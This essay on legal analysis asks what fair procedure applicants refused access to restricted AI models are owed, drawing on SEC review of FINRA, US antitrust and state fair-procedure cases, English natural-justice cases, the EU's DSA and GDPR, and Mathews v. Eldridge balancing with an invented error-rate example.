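| September 2015 | FINRA charges Black and his firm. A panel later fines them $243,000 and bars Black for life. The NAC keeps the bar and cuts the fines to $146,000 |
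| May 2019 | Black and the firm appeal to the SEC |
| October 2023 | With no decision from the SEC, they sue in federal court |
| December 2023 | The SEC lifts the bar, cuts the fines to $73,500, and sends part of the case back to FINRA |
| January 2025 | The Fourth Circuit dismisses their first petition because the SEC's decision isn't final |
| June 2025 | FINRA drops the part that the SEC sent back |
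| January 2026 | The SEC reissues its 2023 order so that a court can review it |
| March 2026 | The SEC refuses to reconsider. The district court dismisses the separate lawsuit. The Fourth Circuit takes up the case again |

The SEC took more than four and a half years to decide the appeal, and Black remained barred from the industry all that time. The SEC then set the bar aside. One reason was that FINRA had handed over some notes and a memorandum too late, an error the SEC did not consider harmless. Black therefore won partly on a procedural right that FINRA is supposed to honour in every case. The decision came about five weeks after he sued, which suggests that the lawsuit may have hurried the SEC along.

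His partial victory also delayed him. Because the SEC had returned some of the charges to FINRA, the Fourth Circuit could not yet review the charges the SEC had upheld. The SEC did not issue an order meant to be final until January 2026. A refused AI applicant could face the same kind of delay if an agency rejected one of the licensing body's grounds and sent the rest back for reconsideration.

In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina called Judge Walker's opinion persuasive but decided only that it lacked jurisdiction in Black's case. The judge explained that the court had had jurisdiction a couple of weeks earlier but lost it when the SEC finished its proceeding, because there was nothing left to stop. Black could make his constitutional arguments to the Fourth Circuit. Pacific Legal Foundation (2026), a law firm that represents Black without charge,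 described the ruling as a near victory and announced that the court "agreed with us on every substantive point".

The foundation also exaggerates a delay that was already bad, blaming the SEC for taking 11 years to reduce the penalty. By the court's dates, a little over eight years passed between FINRA's complaint and the SEC's decision, and FINRA accounted for more than three and a half of them. The court noted that Black had waited more than four years before suing, that the parties had jointly asked for a pause, and that the district had lacked the resources to reach his case until December 2025.

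### When the model is out of date before the appeal ends

Black's case may not be typical, because it was complicated and concerned discipline, where there is usually more to prove than in a refusal. But other cases were also slow. Alpine waited three years for the NAC's decision before the SEC's review could begin, and Smith waited 19 months between the SEC's order and the court's first opinion.

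FINRA's deadlines for deciding a membership application and reviewing a refusal internally add up to about ten months. The applicant then has 30 days to appeal to the SEC. The SEC's guidelines set a target of eight months from the last brief for a decision in an ordinary case. If everyone used all the time allowed, the whole process would take about 19 months, not counting the time for briefs or the NAC's final deliberations.

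A brokerage that wins after 19 months can still open for business, because its market will still exist. But AI companies replace their leading models several times a year. Daybreak Blue, for example, already made no difference on OpenAI's newest general models in November 2026. Someone who spent two years winning an appeal for that kind of access might get looser safeguards only on models that few people still used. The capability might also have become freely available elsewhere by then, in which case the refusal would have stopped protecting anyone before the appeal ended.

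A long appeal may also end without a decision. If the company retired the model, the licensing body could argue that the case was moot, meaning a ruling would no longer make a practical difference. Federal courts make an exception for disputes that end too quickly for review and are likely to happen again to the same person. A tester who applies for every new model would have a good claim to that exception. The statute could avoid the argument by having the body license a kind of work, such as exploit development for clients, so that a successful appeal would also cover later models.

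Many refused applicants would sensibly reapply instead of appealing. But if a refusal counts against later applications, an appeal could still be worthwhile even when the model is no longer available, because a reviewer could correct the record and tell the licensing body to stop making the same mistake with other applicants.

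## What other law requires fair procedure from private bodies that control access?

The SEC can reverse FINRA's refusals only because Congress gave it that power. A voluntary industry body would have no such statute, so if the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) began vetting users, the people it refused would have to rely on general law. In the United States, the main possibilities are antitrust law and a judge-made duty of fair procedure that some states recognise. English judges have developed their own duty of fair procedure, and the European Union regulates both online platforms and automated decisions. Most of these laws give more protection to people losing something they already have than to people applying for it.

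### The dealer who lost his telephone lines

Harold Silver dealt in securities in Dallas and was not a member of the New York Stock Exchange. In 1958 one of his firms arranged private telephone lines to the trading desks of ten member firms, which let him get prices at once. The members needed the exchange's approval, which it gave temporarily. In February 1959 it ordered the members to disconnect the lines. Silver telephoned, wrote and travelled to New York to ask why, but officials told him that the exchange did not disclose its reasons. According to Silver's side, the firm soon stopped operating.

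Silver's side won in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963). The Supreme Court's opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, begins with section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements in restraint of trade. The Court considered cutting off Silver a group boycott, which would normally be illegal per se, meaning that no justification could excuse it. The exchange argued that the Securities Exchange Act required it to police its members' dealings with outsiders. The Court accepted this defence in principle, but only as far as the Act's aims required, and it saw no aim served by not telling Silver why he was cut off. The exchange therefore lost its defence and was liable for triple damages, and the Court never considered whether its reasons for disconnecting him were sound.

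The Court also said a hearing is useful because an organisation that has to state its charges is less likely to make ones it can't support, and the accused person's answer will often correct one-sided information. The exchange worried that informants would be sued for defamation, but the Court replied that the exchange could limit the hearing to the parties and the necessary witnesses. The Court doubted that hearings would be much of a burden, since the exchange already gave them to its own members.

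Silver was in much the same position as someone refused an AI capability, because member firms were willing to supply the service he wanted but an organisation they belonged to forbade it. But he already had the lines, so his case was closer to a revocation than to a first refusal. In 1963 the SEC had no power to review the exchange's individual decisions, and the Court said in the footnotes that such review would make "a different case". Congress gave the SEC that power in 1975. A licensing body whose refusals a government agency could review would therefore have a better defence than the exchange had.

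In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a purchasing cooperative of office supply shops expelled a member, Pacific, without any procedural safeguards. A lower court read *Silver* to mean that this made the expulsion illegal per se under antitrust law. The Supreme Court reversed. Procedure had mattered in *Silver* because the exchange was claiming immunity from antitrust law under a statute. Where nobody claims immunity, whether there was a hearing doesn't change whether a boycott or expulsion is legal under antitrust law.

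Pacific needed to show instead that the cooperative had market power, or unique access to something its competitors needed. It had not alleged either. If a plaintiff shows neither, courts use the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Procedure can still matter as evidence. Pacific said the cooperative's stated reason, an unreported change of ownership, was a pretext for punishing it for going into wholesaling, and the Court agreed that such a motive might be troubling. An organisation that gave no reasons until somebody sued would probably find it harder to rebut an accusation of pretext.

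### When rival AI companies share refusals

Section 1 covers only agreements, so it leaves a company free to decide on its own whom to serve. Anthropic approved the security researcher whom OpenAI's check had rejected, so the two companies had evidently decided separately, and the researcher had no boycott to challenge.

Companies can exchange information about applicants if each still makes its own decision. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court let cement makers warn one another about contractors who abused their supply contracts. The same reasoning would probably apply if OpenAI told Anthropic that an applicant had forged a client reference, and Anthropic then investigated and decided for itself.

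The position changes if the companies agree that one company's refusal, or a joint body's refusal, binds them all. Having made the agreement years before the applicant came along wouldn't help them. In *Silver*, the exchange's members had promised to follow its orders when they joined, and the Court still treated their compliance as collective action. *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961) is an even closer precedent. A trade association refused its seal of approval to a maker of gas burners, and the gas companies in the association would not supply gas for burners without the seal. The manufacturer alleged that its competitors had influenced the tests. The Supreme Court held that the manufacturer had stated a valid antitrust claim. A voluntary licensing body would work in roughly the same way, with a licence in place of the seal and a model in place of the gas.

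Most refused users would still lose. The boycotts the Court has condemned per se mostly aimed to disadvantage competitors, and a lone researcher does not compete with OpenAI. A security firm whose product rivals one of OpenAI's has a more plausible claim, but it would also have to show that the body's members controlled something it could not get elsewhere. According to the law firm Severson & Werson, a group of journalists lost a case over a Hollywood association's membership rules partly because film companies, not the association, decided who got to meet the stars. The AI companies' lawyers would surely mention that Hugging Face used a Chinese model when it could not get help from US ones.

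The companies would also argue that they were keeping attackers out, but courts don't accept every safety argument in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that they could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful. AI companies have a better argument because they need only say that certain customers are dangerous. But that argument would be weaker if the customers they refused were repeatedly their founders' competitors.

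*Governing AI Without Agencies*, an article on self-regulatory organizations for AI, treats antitrust as the main legal limit on them. It recommends due process protections and careful limits on what the companies share. This is good advice, although since *Northwest* a fair hearing has protected such a body from antitrust liability only indirectly.

### The fair procedure doctrine in American states

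State courts have developed a more direct remedy, mostly in cases about doctors and dentists. In *Falcone v. Middlesex County Medical Society* (1961), a New Jersey medical society refused full membership to a licensed doctor because he had trained partly at a college of osteopathy. Local hospitals required membership, so he could no longer treat his patients there. The New Jersey Supreme Court ordered the society to admit him. A private club could choose its members freely, but this society effectively controlled the hospitals and had to use that power reasonably.

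California's courts turned the idea into a duty to use fair procedures, as the California Supreme Court recounted in *Potvin v. Metropolitan Life Ins. Co.* (2000). A dentist named Pinsker applied to join the professional associations of orthodontists. He had done the required coursework but his partner had not, and a member told the associations that the two men shared patients. The associations feared that Pinsker was passing specialist work to someone less qualified, and rejected him without hearing his side. In 1969 the court held that they could not reject him arbitrarily, and in 1974 it held that their decision had to be "both substantively rational and procedurally fair".

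*Pinsker* is probably the best American precedent for a refused AI applicant. Pinsker had never been a member, and the state already allowed him to practise orthodontics. He could earn a living without membership, but the court thought it a practical necessity for an orthodontist who wanted to do well and reach the top of his field. This test is much easier to meet than the one in some due process cases, which requires a complete prohibition on an occupation. A penetration tester who can still work without the strongest model, but at a growing disadvantage, could make the same argument.

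In 1992 the insurer MetLife removed Louis Potvin, an obstetrician, from two of its lists of preferred doctors, which had 16,000 participants, because of his malpractice record. MetLife allowed at most two lawsuits or $50,000 in payments. Potvin had four lawsuits, one of which had settled for $713,000, but all four dated from before MetLife signed him up. He alleged that he had to report the removal to other insurers, which then dropped him too, and that he kept only a small fraction of his patients. Shared refusals could have the same cumulative effect on someone using AI.

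The court held by four votes to three that MetLife could owe Potvin a fair procedure, but only if its power was so great that removal significantly impaired the ability of an "ordinary, competent physician" to practise in the area. Because the test is objective, Potvin's own lost income was relevant but not decisive. The court sent the case back for a trial on whether MetLife had that much power.

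Under this test, OpenAI alone would probably not owe a refused tester fair procedure if Anthropic and Google would still consider her. A joint body whose refusal closed off all three companies would be much more likely to owe it. All three have their headquarters in California, so its courts would be a natural place to sue. The tester would need evidence about ordinary testers, for example that clients in her market now rarely hire anyone without access to the restricted models, which may not yet be true.

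The duty is modest. The body must tell the applicant why it is inclined to refuse and give her a fair opportunity to answer, and its reasons must make sense. In Pinsker's second case, the court said the procedure need not be anything like a trial. In *Boermeester v. Carry* (2023), the same court applied the doctrine to private universities that discipline students, and held that an accused student has no right to cross-examine witnesses at a live hearing. For most AI refusals, an email explaining the problem and a week to reply could be enough.

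### Why other states hold back

Justice Janice Rogers Brown's dissent in *Potvin* gives most of the reasons why other states have not followed California. She thought the majority's test was unpredictable, because an insurer with any significant share of a market could not know in advance whether it owed hearings. She pointed out that textile workers get no hearing before a mass layoff. She also thought the legislature should decide such questions. Bills to give doctors similar rights had failed there in two recent sessions.

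Her complaint about predictability is fair, and it would apply strongly to AI, where the strength of competing models changes every few months. A body might owe fair procedure in March, when only its members had a capability, but not in September, when others had it too. Her comparison with layoffs is less convincing. MetLife removed Potvin because of his own record, whereas an employer that closes a mill makes no finding about any particular worker.

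Other states have taken different approaches. According to *Potvin*, Colorado passed a law that let health insurers drop doctors without cause if both sides had the same notice period. New Hampshire's Supreme Court allowed a doctor's claim to go to trial, but it relied on the duty of good faith in his contract, which would not help an applicant without a contract. More generally, state courts have been more willing to check whether an association followed its own rules in expelling a member than to review whom it admits.

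New York's *Madden v. Queens County Jockey Club* (1947) shows how harsh the traditional rule can be. A racetrack barred a regular racegoer named Madden, who said it had confused him with a notorious man of the same surname. The state's highest court held that the track could exclude anyone for any reason, or none, apart from grounds such as race and creed. The track therefore had no duty to ask Madden who he was, even though asking would have cleared up the mistake he alleged.

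In one American exception outside state law, federal courts have recognised a common-law duty of fair procedure for the private bodies that accredit colleges, because students can get federal aid only if their college is accredited. The duty is light. In *Professional Massage Training Center v. Accreditation Alliance of Career Schools and Colleges* (2015), the Fourth Circuit accepted that the duty existed but ruled for the accreditor and criticised the trial judge for not deferring to it enough. Similar reasoning might apply to a voluntary AI body if the government began to require its approval, for instance as a condition for security firms to get federal contracts.

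### English law and the boxing manager

The leading English case on applicants arose when the Gaming Board, which Parliament had created to clean up gambling, refused Crockfords, a London gaming club, a certificate it needed. The Spectator (1970) noted shortly before the ruling that a body fighting rackets could argue that it should not have to produce confidential reports from police informers.

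Lord Denning said in *R v Gaming Board for Great Britain, ex parte Benaim and Khaida* (1970) that the Board must give applicants a chance to answer the information against them, but need not name its source if that would endanger an informant or otherwise harm the public interest (quoted in Swarbrick, *Natural Justice*, 2018). He compared applicants to immigrants, who had no right to enter the country but did have a right to be heard. Crockfords, the club in the case, still lost, as the Board had told it enough about the Board's concerns for it to respond, and Denning did not require the Board to give reasons for its decision.

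Eight years later a private body came before the High Court in *McInnes v Onslow-Fane*. McInnes had once held licences from the British Boxing Board of Control as a promoter, trainer and master of ceremonies, all of which the board had revoked. He now wanted to be a manager. With his sixth application he asked for an oral hearing and advance notice of anything against him. The board refused him without either. Sir Robert Megarry, the judge, divided such cases into three categories, which the Gibraltar Court of Appeal's *Traffic Commission v. Gillingwater* (1990) sets out:

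- **Forfeiture.** The decision takes away an existing right. The person should have notice of the case against them and a right to answer it. Revoking a user's access to a model would fall here.
- **Expectation.** The applicant has a legitimate expectation of success, typically because they held the licence before and want to renew it. Megarry thought that such a person might need to know what had changed.
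- **Bare application.** The applicant is asking for something new, with no particular reason to expect it. The body must be honest, unbiased and not capricious, but it owes no notice, reasons or hearing.

Megarry put McInnes in the last category, and most refused AI applicants would fall there too. Meeting every item on Anthropic's published list probably wouldn't create a legitimate expectation, because Anthropic warns that doing so does not guarantee approval. *Reasons*, a set of textbook notes from Oxford University Press, explains that a refusal in this category need not rest on any case against the applicant, so the applicant may have nothing to answer.

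Later courts have not treated *McInnes* as settling the question. In Gibraltar, the owner of a private hire car applied to transfer his licence to another man. The Traffic Commission refused because its chairman thought the man could not run the service properly. The owner learned this only later, from the minutes. The Court of Appeal held that the commission should have disclosed its doubts and let him respond. It distinguished *McInnes* because a statute set the commission's procedure and gave a right of appeal, which would be pointless without reasons to appeal against. The decision does not bind English courts, but it suggests that a licensing body that creates a right of appeal may also have to explain its decisions.

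In *Cronin v The Greyhound Board of Great Britain Ltd* (2013), another private sports regulator argued in the Court of Appeal that its disciplinary committee never had to give reasons. Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling changed. Kingsley Napley's *Case update Christopher Cronin v Greyhound Board of Great Britain Ltd* reports that the court found the regulator's position arguably wrong, thought that a duty to give reasons arose at some stage, and declined to follow *McInnes*. According to Bloomsbury's *Updates and Amplifications* (2013), there was still no duty to give reasons at the first hearing, and the test was whether the whole process was fair. *Cronin* was about discipline, so on either reading *McInnes* remains a serious obstacle for someone making a bare application.

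An English applicant also needs a legal route to court. The Court of Appeal held in 1992 that the Jockey Club's disciplinary decisions are not open to judicial review, the usual procedure for challenging public bodies. But in *Nagle v Feilden* (1966), the same court let a horse trainer sue the club for refusing to license women, even though she had no contract with it, because the club controlled all flat racing. In *Wright v The Jockey Club* (1995), a jockey refused a licence on medical grounds sued for lost earnings, and the judge held that the club had to treat him fairly but owed him no duty of care. A refused tester in England might therefore win a fresh decision but no compensation for lost work.

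### Should a bare applicant get so little?

Megarry's rule has some merit. A person who never had a licence has not built a business that depends on one, and some refusals involve no accusation. Megarry remarked that a man "free from any moral blemish" might still be unsuited to a job, and he thought the board was the best judge of that. A hearing would do little for an honest researcher whom OpenAI refused only because it doubted his usefulness.

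McInnes was also not a very sympathetic plaintiff. *Gillingwater* recounts that he had made five similar applications in four years and had once declined an invitation to put his case to the board in person.

But the category is too broad. *Report files for Ainsworth v. Criminal Justice Commission*, a demonstration of legal software that reproduces part of the judgment, shows that Megarry relied on the fact that no one had alleged dishonesty. Many refusals of AI access would involve such an allegation. For example, a licensing body might turn down a tester because it thinks her reference is forged or that she is working for a criminal group. The accusation may be false, and she is the person most likely to be able to disprove it. On Megarry's reasoning, her case looks more like *Benaim* than *McInnes*.

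Existing users have more to lose, which justifies giving them a faster hearing or leaving their access in place for longer, but doesn't justify telling a new applicant nothing. Pinsker and McInnes were both applying to a private body for something they had never had, and California's approach to Pinsker seems better than the approach taken to McInnes. It would be better still to limit the duty to refusals that depend on a fact about the applicant that she could dispute.

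### The Digital Services Act

European law is unusually specific about what online companies must do when they restrict a user. The EU's 2022 Digital Services Act imposes three relevant duties, and article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds another for automated decisions.

| Rule | What it requires | Refusal of AI access | Revocation | Automated identity check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
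| Digital Services Act, article 17 | Hosting services must give specific reasons for removing content or for suspending a service or account over illegal or forbidden content | Probably not covered | Covered if the AI service counts as hosting and the user's own content was the ground | Not covered |
| Article 20 | Online platforms must take complaints free of charge for six months, and may not decide them by automated means alone | Probably not covered | Covered only if the service is also an online platform | Not covered |
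| Article 21 | Users of online platforms can go to a certified outside body, whose decision is not binding | Probably not covered | As for article 20 | Not covered |
| GDPR, article 22 | Human intervention, and a chance to give one's view and contest the decision | Covered if fully automated and significant for an individual | The same | Probably covered if it settles the application |

Article 17 does not apply to a researcher who fails OpenAI's vetting, though its protections would be very useful to one. It covers suspending or ending a service, not declining to start one. The ground must also be that information the user provided was illegal or broke the company's terms, and the researcher has not posted anything. Where the article does apply, the company must state the facts it relied on, whether it used automated means, which term or law the user broke, and how to challenge the decision.

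It is unsettled whether the EU's Digital Services Act protects users whose access to a chatbot is revoked. The Act defines a hosting service as one that stores information at a user's request. A chatbot that keeps a user's conversations and files arguably does this, but it also generates text of its own, which the Act wasn't written to address. If it is a hosting service, a company that closes an account because of the user's prompts would owe the user a statement of reasons. Articles 20 and 21, which cover internal complaints and out-of-court dispute settlement, are less likely to apply, because an online platform must also spread users' information to the public, and a private conversation with a model doesn't do that. The European Commission has considered whether ChatGPT's search feature is a very large online search engine, but that designation would bring other duties, not those in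 Articles 20 and 21, which apply to platforms.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The GDPR is more promising for individuals, since it covers refusals as well as removals. Article 22 restricts decisions made solely by machine that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. The regulation's preamble gives the example of an online credit application that is refused automatically. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented, but it must then offer human intervention and a chance to contest the result. The regulation also applies to companies outside the EU that offer services to people inside it. It protects only individuals, so a security firm could not use it, but an employee whose passport was rejected by an automated system might.

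Two recent rulings of the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened it. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a German bank refused a woman a loan after a credit agency gave her a poor score. The agency said it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise each company could have said the other was responsible, and neither would have owed her an explanation.

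Identity checks often work in the same way. OpenAI uses an outside vendor, Persona, and its staff said they could neither override nor explain the result. If failing an automated check ends an application in practice, *SCHUFA* makes it hard to call the check merely preliminary. Who owes the duty depends on the vendor's role. OpenAI remains responsible if the vendor only processes data on OpenAI's instructions, whereas the credit agency in *SCHUFA* acted on its own account.

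In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of how the system had used her data to reach the result. Sending her the algorithm would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the outcome might be. If the company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she can see. A blanket refusal to discuss results is hard to reconcile with this ruling.

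The Court of Justice has not decided whether being refused a restricted AI model is a significant effect under article 22. Failing an identity check matters little if the applicant can try again with a different passport, but OpenAI's rule against retries makes a failure more serious. The applicant would also have to show that no human played a real part in the decision. Token human involvement does not take a decision outside article 22, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found in 2023 in a case about drivers whom Uber had removed from its app. OpenAI says that it reviews applications after the identity check, so article 22 may not cover people rejected at that stage, because a human may have made the decision. Someone who fails the automated check therefore has a better claim than someone whom OpenAI's staff considered and rejected. The law may also change, since the Commission proposed in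 November 2025 to make it easier for companies to rely on the exception for contracts.

### The company's reply that it can choose its customers

An AI company's lawyer would answer most of this by saying that a business can decide whom to sell to and on what terms. If OpenAI's terms allow no appeals, the lawyer would say, applicants knew that when they applied and could have gone elsewhere. Brown argued similarly in *Potvin* that if MetLife's standard was foolish, patients would insist on the doctors it had dropped, and the market would force it to back down.

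This reply is mostly right for a single company with real competitors, and it is generally consistent with the law. If OpenAI wrongly refuses a researcher, Anthropic can accept them and gain a customer. A duty to hold hearings would also make companies slower to offer dangerous capabilities to anyone beyond a few partners.

The reply is much weaker for a joint body. Its members have agreed not to compete for the people it refuses, so none of them gains by noticing its mistakes. A refused applicant can't go elsewhere, and her consent to the terms means little. MetLife argued that Potvin had waived any right to fair procedure by signing a contract that either side could end "with or without cause". The California Supreme Court held that this clause could not take away a right he otherwise had. So in California, at least, a licensing body powerful enough to owe the duty couldn't avoid it by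 adding a clause to its application form. Contract terms don't remove the GDPR's safeguards either.

Freedom of contract was never complete. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act forbids businesses to turn customers away because of their race, religion, disability or citizenship, among other things. But a law like that doesn't require a company to disclose its reasons, so an applicant who receives a one-line rejection may never find out that she had a claim.

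A voluntary body could also use contract law to protect applicants. If its terms promised reasons and a review, a refused applicant in New York could sue for breach, even though the state's courts might never have imposed those duties. She could enforce only what the body had chosen to promise, and it could change the terms for later applicants.

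## How much process is a refused applicant owed?

A private body that writes its own terms, or a legislature writing them for it, has to decide how much procedure to promise, which depends partly on what procedure is for. Procedure can correct mistakes, as when a penetration tester shows that the client who denied hiring her has confused her with someone else. It also gives people the explanation and the say they deserve in decisions about them, even if nothing they say changes the result. These two purposes support much the same procedure for a wrongly refused applicant, but different procedures for someone the body was right to refuse.

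### The applicant who deserved to be refused

American courts treat procedure mainly as a way to prevent mistakes. In the US Supreme Court's *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), school officials in Chicago had suspended two pupils without a proper hearing. The Court said that procedural rules exist to prevent the government from taking someone's life, liberty or property mistakenly or unjustly, not to prevent the taking itself. If the suspensions were justified, the pupils could claim nothing for the school they had missed, and at most one dollar for the missing hearing unless they could prove that its absence had caused them real distress. The Court allowed the dollar because the right to a hearing doesn't depend on whether the person would have won. It therefore accepted the second reason for procedure, but allowed only token damages on that basis.

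Some philosophers deny that people are owed a fair procedure for its own sake. *Agents of Our Interests* (Reeves, 2025) quotes and disputes Larry Alexander's claim that procedural rights would be unnecessary if an infallible God made the decisions. Christopher Heath Wellman imagines a society that can't find out who robbed its treasury, so it chooses someone to punish by lottery. The lottery happens to pick the thief, a one-in-ten-million chance. Wellman argues that everyone else can complain about the risk they ran, but the thief can't, because she got what she deserved.

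Reeves describes the case from the thief's point of view, in which strangers lock her up and never tell her why or who they are. She might guess the reason, but she can't check it or argue with it. Reeves holds that a right includes the standing to protect it, so a person can demand an account from anyone who seems to be violating it. Reeves also imagines two castaways who have divided an island between them. One has lit a careless bonfire, and the other says it burned down his house. The second man demands fish worth 38 days of labour but won't let the first see the damage. Reeves thinks the first man may withhold the fish until he has seen it, even if the claim is true.

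Suppose a licensing body's screening never made mistakes, and it refused a man who planned to sell exploits to a ransomware gang. On Alexander's view, the body owes him nothing, and an explanation would only waste money and perhaps help him. On Reeves's view, it should still tell him why it refused him and let him question its reasons.

Reeves's argument is persuasive about prison but only partly applies to AI access. It starts from rights that people already have, such as liberty, and nobody has an obvious right to use OpenAI's model. A right is at stake, however, if the law forbids a willing company to sell to an applicant, or if the licensing body accuses the applicant of a crime. Reeves also limits the process owed to what is reasonable given the right at stake. For an ordinary refusal, this probably supports an honest reason and a chance to reply, but not a hearing with witnesses.

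In practice, a licensing body can't reserve its procedure for people it has wrongly refused, because it doesn't know who they are. It has to give an applicant whose clients run ransomware the same procedure as an honest security tester. The philosophical dispute therefore matters mainly when an explanation is very unlikely to change the outcome.

### What *Mathews v. Eldridge* weighs

The error-correcting view is easier to build on, because a designer can estimate how many mistakes a procedure fixes and what it costs. American courts do this with a test from the US Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge received federal disability benefits for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, consulted his doctor and a psychiatrist, and told him by letter that he no longer seemed to be disabled. The letter gave reasons and invited more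 evidence. Eldridge disputed the finding in writing, but the agency kept to its view and the payments stopped. He could have had a hearing after that, but he argued that the Constitution entitled him to one before the payments stopped.

The Court considered the private interest at stake; the risk of error under the existing procedure and how far extra safeguards would reduce it; and the public interest, including the cost of those safeguards. It ruled against Eldridge, reasoning that he would get back pay if he won a later hearing, so he stood to lose only the use of the money in the meantime. The question was medical, and doctors can answer such questions well on paper. Hearings for everyone would be expensive, and the Court warned that the cost might "come out of the pockets of the deserving". But back pay would not have undone the harm Justice Brennan described in his dissent: Eldridge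 had lost his home to foreclosure and his furniture to repossession, and the family was sleeping in one bed.

Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court had required far more procedure. New York City gave welfare recipients seven days' notice before cutting them off, told them why, and let a senior official consider their written reply. The Court held that this was not enough. Recipients had to be able to appear in person, question the witnesses against them and bring a lawyer if they could get one. An impartial official had to decide on the evidence given at the hearing and state the reasons. Their situation was different because welfare paid for their food and housing, so anyone wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while the dispute was resolved.

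The facts in dispute were also of a different kind. Juan DeJesus, one of the plaintiffs, had lost his payments for refusing treatment for drug addiction, but he said he didn't use drugs. An official can't easily tell from a letter whether such a claim is true.

Neither case would bind a private licensing body, and both concerned people losing benefits they already had. But anyone designing a procedure would have to consider the three factors anyway, and they lead to some definite recommendations about refusals of AI access.

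The tester has much less at stake than DeJesus had, since she doesn't depend on the model for food. But she is worse off than Eldridge in one respect, because the government could repay his missing benefits, while a licensing body can't give her back six months' use of a model that has since gone out of date.

The risk of error depends on why the body refused the applicant. Documents can settle whether an accreditation is real or a business registration is a year old, much as they could settle Eldridge's medical condition. A dispute over whether the applicant forged a client reference is more like the one over DeJesus. A body could therefore decide most cases on paper and offer a call when the refusal depends on doubting the applicant's honesty.

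The public interest weighs less heavily against hearings for refused applicants than for people whose access is revoked, a difference not discussed in the reported cases. Hearings were expensive in *Goldberg* partly because the city had to keep paying people until the hearing was over. But a refused applicant has no access while she appeals, so her appeal puts nobody in danger unless she wins it. This partly makes up for her weaker claim.

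Eldridge also got quite a lot of procedure before he lost. Under the scheme the Court approved, the agency told people its tentative view and reasons, summarised the evidence, let them see the file, and considered their reply. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises a refused applicant all of this.

Mashaw argues in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* that the *Mathews* balancing test concentrates on technique and neglects questions of value. The test has no obvious place for the idea that people should know why they were refused. Lawrence Solum's *Procedural Justice* (2004) notes that the US Supreme Court seems to allow even notice and a chance to be heard to be dropped if the balance of interests is against them. A licensing body can avoid this by always giving notice, a basic reason and a chance to reply, and using the balance to decide what to add.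 This fits the Court's remark in *Mathews* that the essence of due process is notice of the case and an opportunity to meet it.

### An invented example

No licensing body for AI users exists, so there are no real error rates to weigh. The figures below are invented to show which quantities matter.

Suppose 10,000 people apply, 20 of them malicious, and the licensing body refuses 90 percent of the malicious applicants and 8 percent of the rest. It then refuses 18 malicious applicants and about 798 legitimate ones, so about 98 percent of its refusals are mistakes. The screening is fairly good, but there are 499 legitimate applicants for each malicious one, so even a small error rate produces many mistaken refusals.

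Half of the wrongly refused applicants appeal, and 75 percent of those succeed. All 18 malicious applicants who were refused also appeal, and 10 percent succeed. Appeals therefore restore access for about 299 legitimate users and admit about 1.8 malicious ones. They do net harm only if the harm from one wrongful admission is more than about 166 times the benefit to one restored user.

The 166 comes from multiplying three ratios. There are about 44 wrongly refused applicants for every malicious one. The wrongly refused are half as likely as the malicious to appeal, and 7.5 times as likely to win if they do. The last ratio measures how well the appeal distinguishes the two groups, and a designer can do the most to change it. If the body instead restored 299 legitimate users by approving refused applicants at random, it would let in nearly seven malicious ones.

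The appeal still nearly doubles the number of malicious applicants who get in, adding 1.8 to the two that screening had already missed. The threshold also depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Legitimate users restored | Malicious users admitted | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 299 | 1.8 | 166 |
| 200 applicants are malicious, not 20 | 294 | 18 | 16 |
| Screening wrongly refuses 1% of legitimate applicants, not 8% | 37 | 1.8 | 21 |
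| Only 10% of the wrongly refused appeal | 60 | 1.8 | 33 |
| Only 13% of their appeals succeed | 52 | 1.8 | 29 |
| Malicious applicants win 30% of appeals | 299 | 5.4 | 55 |
| Malicious applicants win 1% of appeals | 299 | 0.18 | 1,663 |

The case for allowing appeals can disappear if several assumptions change at once. If there are 200 malicious applicants, their appeals succeed 30 percent of the time, and only a tenth of wrongly refused applicants appeal, then appeals restore access to 59 legitimate users and admit 54 malicious ones.

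The 13 percent in the table comes from Oregon's prisons. They held more than 10,000 disciplinary hearings in 2018, and hearing officers dismissed about 13 percent of the cases, according to Resnik in *Constituting Security and Fairness*. Those were first hearings for prisoners, not appeals by software testers, and a dismissal doesn't prove that the prisoner was innocent. But the figure suggests that hearings change some outcomes even where officials have little reason to be sympathetic, and that 75 percent may be optimistic.

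Reversal rates in *Mathews* varied even more depending on how the parties counted. The rate was as high as 58.6 percent among disability decisions appealed after a first reconsideration, but 3.3 percent overall. The invented body has the same problem. Its reviewers reverse 72 percent of the refusals they see, 37 percent of all refusals, and 3 percent of all decisions. A critic could quote the first figure and the body could quote the last. The Court was also wary of such statistics because people could add new evidence on appeal. A reversal might therefore reflect the new evidence rather than a mistake by the first official.

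### What limited access does to the threshold

Whether the appeal does more good than harm depends heavily on what access is worth to a successful applicant. Suppose it is worth $10,000 to a legitimate user, counting the benefit to the people whose systems she protects. The threshold of 166 is then about $1.7 million of harm per wrongful admission, which is not very high for a cyberattack. If a malicious user had a 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion of damage that he couldn't have caused without access, the expected harm would be $10 million. The appeal would then produce $3 million of benefits and $18 million of harm.

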